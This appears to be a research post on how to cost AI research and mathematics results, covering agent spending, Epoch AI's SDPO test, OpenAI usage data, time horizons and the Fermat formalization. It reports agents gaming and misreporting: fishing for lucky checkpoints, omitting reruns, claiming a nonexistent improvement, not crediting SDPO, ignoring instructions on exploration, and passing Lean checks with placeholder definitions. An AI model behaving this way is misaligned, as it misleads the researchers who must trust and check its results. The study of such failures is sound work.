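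Spending on tokens and spending on chips can partly replace each other. An agent that thinks carefully may drop a bad idea before testing it, while one with plenty of chips can try hundreds of settings without much thought. Agents used a lot of trial and error in 2026 tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They had constant access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 per run, and in most runs experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly rearrangements of a few settings. A low token bill in this field may therefore mean only that the agent searched by running experiments instead of reasoning.

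### Inventing a training method for $6,000

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had a fixed experiment budget of 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and had to beat a strong existing method.

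Neither agent's method came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training significantly slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains from outside the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, though the agent misleadingly claimed one.

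Sol achieved 15% of the gain for $6,000, but $40,000 would not necessarily have bought all of it. Sol had not found a useful new method that more money could have developed, so a larger budget might only have paid for more variations on old ones.

Running more experiments can make a useless method look good. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random differences between them, though the transcripts show they recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Suppose a new method has no effect and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 10 runs will then score about 1.5 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points above. An agent that compares its best run with the old method's average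 can report an improvement that comes entirely from the number of runs.

Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only briefly and only for some of the scores. Both write-ups described their new mechanisms in detail, though these had little effect, and barely mentioned earlier work. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves. Using such agents therefore also takes researchers' time, and checking a result takes at least as long when it turns out to be worthless.

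GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name but did not mention SDPO in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and making it work. Astra's score also can't be used to estimate what inventing SDPO would have cost, since its training had supplied the idea.

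The study covers only one invention, which Epoch AI chose after the invention had succeeded. Many human projects with $6,000 worth of chip time would presumably have failed to match it too. The study is good evidence that two leading models of mid-2026 could not produce an advance of this size on request, even with thousands of dollars of experiments. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would find something useful if they could choose the problem. Owen and Bye consider progress exceptionally fast and think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

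### Who accepts the result

Unlike the Epoch AI study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research with no score to improve. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent with ample resources. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering on both questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

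Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to get reviews from AI tools. A larger budget would probably not have helped much, because the agents would have spent the extra money on the smaller questions they had settled for.

A judge who asked only for working code might have counted two successes. The original authors counted none, so by their standard the cost per accepted result has no upper limit. They knew the questions better than any referee, though they may have preferred their own way of answering them. Conference reviewers are a weaker check, because they are short of time and their verdicts vary a good deal by chance. A developer could submit papers until one got in and then report that paper's cost without mentioning the rejections.

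The cost of a result can depend on who judges it, even when the result is measurable. Careful reruns of solutions from the NanoGPT tests showed that Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and called some of the others brittle. If each run used its full $10,000, a 1% speedup from Opus 4.8 cost about $6,700 counting the whole measured gain, and $11,100 counting only the changes the maintainer would have accepted. For GPT-5.5, the figures are $10,000 and $20,000.

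Machine-learning research has no equivalent of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs with the same result whoever runs it, even if mathematicians may disagree about whether a theorem matters. An employer's standard can also be higher than a benchmark's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization sets for an employee.

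### What OpenAI's researchers spend

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports how much the company's own staff use agents. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day at list prices, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes everyone in the research organization, some of whom manage projects or build infrastructure.

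A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. The table combines the August spending figure with figures from the November report, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median agent use per researcher per day, at list price | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
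| Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Delegated tasks of four to eight human hours that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |

The dollar figures measure spending, which is an input to research. Completed tasks are an output, but they don't measure research progress any more than spending does, because a laboratory can complete many tasks without improving its models or learning anything important.

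The spending roughly quadrupled in two months, which matches the rate in the title of Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some people used far more than the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day.

These budgets cover only reasoning. A researcher who keeps 100 H100s busy around the clock uses another $4,800 worth of chip time a day, twice the median token bill of $2,400. The cost per completed task can't be calculated, because the $2,400 covers everything a researcher uses agents for, and OpenAI reports success rates without stating the number of tasks.

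The success rates also depend on a judge. In the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out the uncertain cases. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The November figures include only tasks that agents finished without human intervention, a stricter and more useful standard.

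The rise from 23% to 46% could come partly from a change in which tasks researchers delegated. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference. If researchers had started by delegating only the coding tasks, then replaced 39% of them with checks on training runs, the success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% with no change in the model. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed. But its September report describes researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would tend to lower the success rate, so the models probably did improve.

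### From completed tasks to progress

Completing more tasks speeds up research only if those tasks were holding it back. Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that charts in OpenAI's November report show researchers' agent use growing about tenfold since July while the number of experiments per researcher almost leveled off. A shortage of chips could explain this, since agents can write code for new experiments faster than a laboratory can run them. But the experiments may also have become larger or better chosen, in which case research would have progressed more than the count suggests.

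OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of agent use, code and experiments. It also noted that its researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, at a time when the company had much more compute than in 2025. The Rundown AI reports that people at OpenAI credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

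METR measured progress more directly at Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the period of comparison as March 2024 to October 2025. The cause is less certain than the speedup, because METR had no control group and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling of the rate of progress would be enormous, but it is still far smaller than the tenfold growth in agent use at OpenAI. The two companies may differ, but growth in token use should not be treated as a measure of growth in research.

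### Spending as evidence of usefulness

One can reasonably argue that high spending shows agents are useful. OpenAI argues that usage-based prices let customers "spend more as they find more value". A business that raises its spending month after month has seen the agents fail as well as succeed, and still judges them worth the total cost. In this respect, its repeated purchases are better evidence than an announcement that covers only successes.

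The argument is weaker for OpenAI's own researchers, because they don't pay list price. OpenAI spent 33 to 67 cents on inference per dollar of revenue in late 2025. At that rate, $2,400 worth of use at list price would cost the company about $800 to $1,600. The researchers don't pay that themselves, so they may use an agent for work they wouldn't buy at full price.

Switching models can also raise the dollar figure. When Astra went on sale around the beginning of September, its list prices were 1.67 to 2 times Sol's. If researchers switched from Sol to Astra between August and October, up to half of the fourfold rise could have come from Astra's higher prices.

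OpenAI also has reasons largely unrelated to research for encouraging heavy use by its staff. They find faults in the product by using it, and their usage helps to sell it. The same post contains both the argument about customers and the figure that OpenAI's research organization uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

Still, OpenAI could use the chips to train models or serve paying customers, so it gives something up when its researchers run agents all day. Its managers would have good reason to cut back if they thought they were getting nothing in return.

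OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI. This is more informative than a usage bill because respondents had to name a sacrifice, but the trade was hypothetical and they were judging their employer's product. Researchers OpenAI interviewed also criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". OpenAI could learn more by giving some teams a smaller agent budget for a few months and having reviewers judge the research without knowing which teams had the smaller budget.

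## Comparing compute with years of human effort

OpenAI's staff were comparing machines with people when they said what share of their colleagues they would give up for agents. Reports about mathematics usually compare how long a problem was open, such as 80 years, with the hours an AI system took to solve it. Both figures can be accurate, but the hours are time the system spent working, while the 80 years are the time since someone asked the question. For much of that time, nobody may have been working on an answer.

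### Old problems and the work put into them

Erdős left his problems scattered over more than 1,000 papers. Bloom began collecting them in early 2023 because he found it hard to tell which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Bloom and Adamczewski write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI later solved had been obscure until Bloom's website popularized them, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Such a problem could have been open for 50 years and received only a few afternoons of serious work.

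Some problems listed as open had already been solved, so their age mostly measures how long the solution was overlooked. On 25 December 2025, Barreto posted an AI proof for problem 333, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. When a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems marked as open, it reported four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten.

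By contrast, Bloom counts the unit distance problem among the famous problems of its field, with numerous papers and partial results on it. But mathematicians generally believed that Erdős's conjecture was true, so much of their effort probably went into trying to prove it. We can learn little from that effort about how hard the conjecture was to disprove.

Binder measures attention by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention a problem, which is a better measure than the problem's age. Between 1975 and 2025, mathematicians solved about 1% of the 300 most-mentioned problems each year, and the rate was about the same for the top ten as for the rest. At a steady 1% a year, 45% of problems would still be open after 80 years, so it is fairly normal for even an often-mentioned problem to stay open that long. It is much more impressive that almost a third of the 300 were solved in the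 six months after May 2026, most of them by AI.

Even a count of papers misses most of the failures, because mathematicians seldom publish an attempt that went nowhere. Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, is a rare case where some of the failures were counted. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that people produced 621 incorrect proofs in the first year after a large prize was offered in 1908. Those attempts took human effort, but most of them probably had no chance of success. The theorem was open for more than 350 years, and Andrew Wiles worked on it for seven years before he proved it.

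A machine's hours also leave out earlier work, such as the algebraic number theory behind the unit distance disproof. A person who found the same disproof would also have used that theory without spending time developing it. A comparison can count the earlier work for both sides or for neither, but "80 years against a few hours" counts it only for the people.

### A 2,000-fold saving

An estimate that circulated online expresses this contrast in dollars. It assumes that people had spent 100,000 hours thinking about a problem and values their time at $20 an hour, for a total of $2 million. It puts the drop in the cost of frontier mathematics at 2,000-fold at least. That implies a machine cost of $1,000, which is also the rumored price of the unit distance disproof.

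The figure of 100,000 hours is an acknowledged guess. We can check it roughly against Binder's estimate that a mathematics paper takes about 0.37 years of full-time research, or 740 hours if a working year has 2,000. At that rate, 100,000 hours is enough for about 135 papers. That number is plausible for a famous problem with an 80-year literature, but 20 or 500 papers would be plausible too.

The table changes one part of the estimate at a time. The numbers of papers and problems and the higher wage are assumptions.

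| Change | Human cost | Machine cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 hours at $20: $2 million | $1,000 | 2,000-fold |
| 20 papers' worth of human work | 14,800 hours at $20: $296,000 | $1,000 | 300-fold |
| A wage of $100 an hour | 100,000 hours at $100: $10 million | $1,000 | 10,000-fold |
| The machine tried 100 problems and solved one | $2 million | $100,000 | 20-fold |
| Only the successful work on each side | 740 hours at $20: $14,800 | $1,000 | 15-fold |

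Changing several inputs together widens the range further. If the human effort is 20 papers' worth of work at $20 an hour and the machine needs 100 attempts, the saving is a factor of 3. If the human effort is 500 papers' worth at $100 an hour and the run costs $100, Rybin's lowest price, the saving is a factor of 370,000.

Better data on hours and wages would narrow this range but wouldn't fix the main fault, which is that the estimate includes the cost of all human failures and none of the machine's. The last row of the table removes this fault by counting only successes. Binder does the same, comparing the human effort behind one paper with an average solving cost of $110. At $20 an hour, the saving is 135-fold. Binder considers one paper a rough lower bound on the human effort.

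The $110 figure excludes Navier–Stokes, which Binder prices at $2.7 million. That would buy 135,000 hours of work at $20 an hour, or about 68 working years, and 13 or 14 working years at $100 an hour. A small group of specialists who already knew Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method might not have needed longer than that. They would certainly have needed more than 88 hours, so the machine's clear advantage on this problem, the hardest with a published cost, was speed.

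### Timing people and models on the same problems

These guesses about human hours are unnecessary when people and models work on the same problems and someone records the time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) uses such records from Project Euler, a website that publishes computational mathematics problems with numerical answers. The site records how long after publication each registered user first submits the right answer. The paper combines these times for 50 problems with 3,840 attempts by AI systems.

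They were testing an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had proposed that machines search quickly but less cleverly than people, so that they fall behind as problems get harder. Holmes and Schmitt wrote this as

machine effort = a × (human time)^b

where b is above 1 if Gowers is right. For machine effort, they divided the tokens from all attempts at a problem by the number of successful attempts. This charges the model for its failures, which matters because the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median success.

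For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the exponent b was 0.64. When a problem took people ten times as long, the model needed only about 4.4 times as many tokens per success, and when it took them a hundred times as long, about 19 times as many. Using the fitted value of a, the model needed around 60,000 tokens for a problem that took the fastest people an hour, which would cost $3 even at $50 per million tokens. The exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 systems with usable data. The other five were all agent scaffolds, and most of their estimates were very uncertain.

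The R² of this fit was 0.54, so differences in human time account for about 54% of the variation in the logarithm of the token cost. Two problems that take people equally long can therefore have quite different token costs.

Holmes and Schmitt left out any problem that a model solved in fewer than half of its attempts. This removed only three of the 50 problems for GPT-5.4, but those three would show a machine's disadvantage most clearly. The exponent rose to 0.75 when the threshold was lowered to a quarter of attempts and fell to 0.51 when it was raised to three quarters, staying below 1 in both cases. A problem that the model never solved can't be included at any threshold, because its cost per success is infinite. The exponent therefore describes how cost grows among problems that a model can usually solve, which excludes most open research problems.

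The human times are also unusual because the clock starts when the site publishes a problem, so late answers may come from people who started late. Holmes and Schmitt therefore used the geometric mean of the five fastest times, which was typically under half an hour. This baseline leaves out everyone who was slower or gave up, much as a company leaves out failed runs when it reports only the successful one. Some of the fastest people may also have used AI.

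Superior reasoning is not the only possible explanation for the low exponent. Project Euler problems require both an idea and a program, and models write programs very fast. Holmes and Schmitt imagine a person who thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, and a model that thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15. The model finishes in one hour instead of two and a half, even though it is slower at the mathematics. Models may also check their answers at length even on easy problems, which would increase the compute used on those problems and flatten the curve.

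### Time horizons

METR's time horizons use human time to measure ability instead of cost. Ideally, a fixed panel of qualified people does every task against the clock, and the model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon does not measure the model's own time or cost, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes or fail after spending thousands of dollars. The model's budget still affects its horizon, as AISI's security tests showed.

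Holmes and Schmitt applied the method to Project Euler. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had the longest horizon, at 4.3 hours, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 10.1. The best horizon had doubled about every 75 days over the preceding year. Only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the horizons of the top models, so these figures depend on very little data on the hardest problems.

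Time horizons depend even more on whose time counts. GPT-5.4's horizon was 2.7 hours when calculated from the fastest person on each problem and 107 hours when calculated from the 50 fastest, even though the model's answers were the same. Holmes and Schmitt had good reasons not to use the larger group, since many of its members had probably started late, but any horizon changes when the baseline comes from slower people.

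Extending such a curve beyond the tested tasks is even riskier, which matters because research problems often take people months. Holmes and Schmitt also fitted a simpler model, in which a fatal mistake is equally likely in each hour of work, so the chance of success halves with every 4.1 hours a problem would take a person. The two curves nearly agree on a four-hour problem. On a 40-hour problem, METR's curve gives GPT-5.4 about a 6% chance of success and the simpler one gives it about 0.1%. A laboratory would therefore expect to need 16 attempts under METR's curve and about 900 under the simpler one.

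The mathematician Daniel Litt, interviewed for Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt*, called human time "not a great way to think about difficulty". The best students in the world have about an hour and a half for each problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Litt thinks professional mathematicians would take longer on many of them, because they would fiddle around and lack the motivation of a contest. The same problem could then count as a 90-minute task or a longer one, depending on who solved it.

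In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished physics research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. At $100 an hour, an expert would cost more than 250 times as much if each calculation took eight hours, and more than 60 times as much if it took two. Counting the one failure raises Astra's cost per correct answer by only about 2%.

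Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained mistakes, so the experts' success rate was also below 100%. The $3 does not include choosing the question. Each calculation was well defined before Astra received it, and a physicist who reaches that point has often already done a good part of the research.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Formalization allows a closer comparison because people and machines produce the same kind of output. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was leading a human project to formalize the same theorem with a five-year grant of £1 million. The grant period is about 166 times as long as Claude's 11 days, which could be read as a 166-fold speedup.

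The five years were planned, though, not measured. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) reports that the project had been running for just over eight months in June 2025, so it was less than two years old when Claude finished. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. On the fifth morning of Claude's run, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks to complete the argument for one major theorem, and they finished it that evening, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

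The two projects also set out to do different things.

| | Claude's run | Buzzard's project |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days, measured | Five years, planned |
| Cost | About $300,000 at list price, output tokens only | £1 million grant |
| Argument | Wiles's proof, following a 1995 account | A more modern proof |
| What it may assume | Only Lean's axioms | Mathematics known by the 1980s |
| Human work it builds on | Mathlib, plus 106 files adapted from two human projects | Mathlib |
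| Other aims | A written walk-through | Additions to Mathlib and a guide to the modern proof |

Claude's task was larger in one respect, since it had to prove the older results that Buzzard could assume. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard compares his task to formalizing the main papers by Wiles and Richard Taylor, about 150 pages, but not the works they cite. But he also spent most of 2025 on a result known since the 1960s that he could have assumed. He wanted some of its main ingredients in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, for others to use.

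Claude's 13 million lines are not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Mathlib does not accept AI reviews and that its human reviewers already have hundreds of submissions waiting. A year of human work that other mathematicians can build on may be worth the money, even if it is a slow way to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

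The difference in cost is much smaller than the difference in time. Anthropic reports about six billion output tokens from a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and The Next Web estimates their cost at $300,000, using Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million. The outlet calls this an illustration, since nobody actually paid that amount. If the agents also read 25 to 128 cached tokens for each one they wrote, at $0.40 per million, the total is $360,000 to $607,000. Buzzard's grant is $1.3 million at an assumed $1.30 to the pound, which is only two to four times as much.

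The 11 days are elapsed time, and dozens of agents were working. If there were 50, they put in up to 13,200 agent-hours, or 6.6 human working years, which is in the same range as a project that employs a few people for five years. Claude finished much faster largely because many agents worked at once, through nights and weekends, which people can imitate only by hiring more mathematicians.

Both figures appear to leave out some of the work. The six billion tokens seem to cover only the run that succeeded, although several earlier, failed attempts by Claude supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof. Those attempts broke down because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that tracks which theorems depend on which. On the human side, the £1 million leaves out any time that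 volunteers and colleagues gave without payment from the grant.

An older rule of thumb gives another estimate of the human effort. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005) estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week, or 40 working hours. At that rate, the 150 pages by Wiles and Taylor would take 6,000 hours, or three working years. But Claude also formalized much of the literature behind them, which Buzzard puts at thousands of pages. Formalizing 3,000 pages would take 120,000 hours, or 60 working years. At $50 an hour, that would cost $6 million, 20 times the price of Claude's output.

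The rule is based on textbooks and the tools of 2005. Research papers take longer to formalize because they are denser and rely on more outside results, but better software and Mathlib now make the work faster. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) adjusts only for the greater density. Assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as long as a textbook page, it estimates that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would need 132,800 person-hours. The formalization took 17 hours, which is nearly four orders of magnitude less.

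Without the assumed factor of 20, the estimate of human effort is 6,640 hours and the ratio falls from about 7,800 to 390. The ratio also compares 17 hours of elapsed time with 6,640 hours of labor. If 100 agents had shared the formalization, they could have worked up to 1,700 hours in total, and the human figure would be only about four times that. Cook is right that getting a formal proof within a day is a huge practical change, but it is far less certain how much less work the proof took.

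### What a fair comparison needs

The model and the people it is compared with should also start from the same knowledge. On Schwartz's Möbius band problem, knowing one earlier proof could save a student years, so a model that has read such a proof should be compared with people who have read it too. Sometimes the human has the advantage, as when a model has to prove in Lean a standard theorem that a human author can cite in one line.

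The comparison should then count time until other people can rely on the result. Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles took another year to repair it with Taylor's help. People who count the human time spent on the proof normally include that year, but the hours reported for an AI proof usually stop when the model produces an argument or when Lean accepts it.

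Lean greatly reduces the work of checking proofs but does not eliminate it. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code, and someone has to read the arguments in the rest. AI-written Lean code also needs certain tests before people trust it, and by mid-November nobody had run them systematically for this release, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog.

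Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. Buzzard took a similar view of Claude's Fermat proof. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was right, and he wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the formalization. He was excited that machines could now check the rest of the literature.

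Human papers usually explain more than accounts of AI results do. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) used software that scores texts by their wording to compare public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The human papers scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on explaining methods, 1.1 higher on raising further questions, and 0.7 higher on stating assumptions and limits. The AI accounts put more emphasis on having solved the problem. Wording is only a rough sign of how much a reader learns, and most of the AI accounts came from a few research groups. Still, if one text solves a problem and another also teaches a reusable method, the ratio of their costs compares two different products.

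A proper trial would choose open problems in advance, give specialists and models the same papers, and record every hour and token, including those spent on failed attempts. Referees would judge the answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, and other mathematicians would then try to use the arguments. Paying specialists $100 an hour for 200 hours on each of 50 problems would alone cost $1 million, about 50 times the nominal bill for Astra's run on Bloom's conjectures. First Proof could start more cheaply by asking its contributors how many hours they spent on the problems they submitted and on the ones they gave up.

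## Repeating a result, and what must be disclosed to do so

Comparing a machine's hours with years of human work assumes that the machine could repeat the result in about the same time. For a proof found by AI, repeating the result can mean running a checker on the finished proof, giving the model the same problem to see whether it finds a proof, or giving it new problems of the same kind.

Anyone can recheck a verified proof. Rubinstein confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without access to the model that found it. But rechecking can't show whether Claude would find a proof if Alpöge started over, or how it would do on the next famous conjecture.

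### Checking, searching again and solving new problems

The value of a formal check also depends on the definitions used in the proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a failed attempt to have AI agents formalize the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The argument relies on deep number theory that Lean's library mostly lacks, and the system's rules did not allow the agents to assume the missing theorems. The agents instead used a dummy record in place of a number field, one of the main objects in the argument, and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The file passed Lean and the project's automatic tests, but it proved nothing about actual number fields. Later steps needed a real number field, so the agents got stuck and never reached the final theorem. A passing check on part of a project is therefore worth little until the final theorem, stated with standard definitions,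 also passes.

Searching again and solving new problems can also give very different results. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google scaffold in which many copies of a model propose strategies, criticize one another's proposals and merge those that survive. On 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science, the scaffold proved 54% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55% with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the two versions often succeeded on different theorems. At least one version succeeded on 77.3% of the theorems, so both succeeded on only about 32%, and each proved fewer than 60% of the theorems the other did.

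Some of this disagreement may come from the automatic grader, which graded about 90% of a separate set of proofs correctly. Two runs of the same model might also agree more often than runs of two different models. Still, a success rate can be stable across a large set of problems even if success on any one of them is uncertain.

### What the hours meant in older computer proofs

Mathematicians have relied on long computer calculations since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem. The theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions have different colors. Appel and Haken reduced the question to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which a computer checked.

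In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether one can color every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. They proved that this is impossible once the numbers reach 7,825. In 2020, Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues set a record by finding the two prime factors of RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a public challenge.

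| Result | Reported computing | How to confirm the result |
|---|---|---|
| Four-color theorem (1976) | About 1,200 hours | Check every arrangement again |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples (2016) | 800 processor cores for about two days, or roughly 38,000 core-hours | Check a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which anyone can rebuild from a 68-gigabyte file |
| Factors of RSA-250 (2020) | About 2,700 core-years, or 24 million core-hours | Multiply two primes, which takes a fraction of a second |

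In all three cases, the hours were the running time of a method the researchers had published. Other people could run the method again and expect it to take about as many hours, or fewer on faster machines. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson and three colleagues proved the four-color theorem again with a similar method and only 633 arrangements. Boudot's team used free software, so anyone with enough processors could factor RSA-250 again.

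The factoring figure also helps predict how much compute it takes to factor other numbers. A few months earlier, the same team had factored RSA-240, which is ten digits shorter, in about 900 core-years. Someone factoring a different 250-digit number of the same kind could expect to need about 2,700 core-years.

The hours reported for an AI result are not tied to a published method in this way. Outsiders can't run an unreleased model. Even the company can't expect to get the same run twice, because a model normally chooses each token partly at random, and one different token early on can lead to a different argument. The model can also change, as it did when OpenAI switched to a further trained version during the Navier–Stokes run, and companies eventually withdraw older models from sale.

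When a company reports one run of an unreleased model, outsiders cannot tell whether that run was typical, because they cannot run the model themselves. Factoring programs also make random choices, but their total work is fairly predictable, and anyone can check this by running them several times.

### Rerunning the unit distance disproof

Released models remove part of this difficulty. Brown's claim that GPT-5.5 could have disproved the unit distance conjecture is based on the best-known attempt to repeat an AI result with a released model. He said on No Priors that several people had managed this after OpenAI's announcement, though he did not name them. They asked GPT-5.5 to list ways to tackle the problem, picked a promising one, and told the model to explore it further. After enough rounds, the model arrived at the disproof.

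Brown did not say what these people had spent, and he called the budget of OpenAI's original run "dirt cheap" without giving a figure. He guessed that a general scaffold that explored every approach on the list, with nobody choosing among them, would cost between $1,000 and $100,000.

An invented example shows how much money choosing the right approach can save. Suppose the model lists ten approaches, then ten ways to continue each of them, then ten ways to continue each of those. Exploring each option costs $10, and only one sequence of three choices leads to the disproof. Someone who always chooses correctly pays for three explorations, or $30. A scaffold that explores every option pays for 10 + 100 + 1,000 explorations, or $11,100, and also needs a way to recognize a correct disproof.

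The people who steered GPT-5.5 could do so well because OpenAI had already published the disproof. Their success is good evidence that GPT-5.5 can carry out the argument when steered in the right direction, but much weaker evidence that it would have found the argument alone. Brown offered only an estimate for that.

Lin and colleagues came closer to an unaided search. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem in their scaffold, without internet access. The scaffold carried partial results and failed attempts forward, and after 15 rounds of exploration the model produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's disproof. They don't report the run's cost, whether the prompt asked for a disproof, or whether an expert checked the draft. The run shows that a second company's model could reach the main idea, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate or a price.

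### A related conjecture, eight times

The most carefully documented rerun concerns a different problem, about the sums and products of pairs taken from a set of n numbers. The numbers from 1 to n give few distinct sums but many distinct products, and the first n powers of 2 do the opposite. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that every set of n numbers gives close to n² distinct sums, close to n² distinct products, or both. Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues disproved this for real numbers soon after OpenAI's unit distance result, which inspired their work.

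Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, tested whether a released model could have done the same. Huang used a version of GPT-5.5 Pro dated April 23, 2026, before either disproof was public, with web search and other tools turned off. Huang prompted it first for a proof plan, then for a complete proof, and then for a critical review. Seven of eight independent trials ended in a correct proof. In the other, the model found a gap that it could not close.

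The trials used an average of 132,400 reasoning tokens. At GPT-5.5 Pro's output price of $180 per million tokens, the reasoning cost about $24 per trial, or $27 per correct proof including the failed trial. The input and written answers would add to this cost. Two of the seven proofs used a construction substantially different from any that people or companies had published, so the model did not take the same route every time.

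Huang, however, told the model in the system prompt that the theorem had recently been proved and that mathematicians had accepted it. Huang estimates that removing the hint that the conjecture was true would roughly double the compute, because one could run separate attempts to prove and disprove it. That would bring the cost to about $54 per correct proof.

Doubling is probably too small a correction, because it assumes that the model would still succeed in seven of eight attempts without being told that a proof exists. Models often give up when a problem appears to be open, and Huang did not test the prompt without this assurance. If only one attempt in eight succeeded, each correct proof would cost about $380, which is still very cheap but 14 times the original figure.

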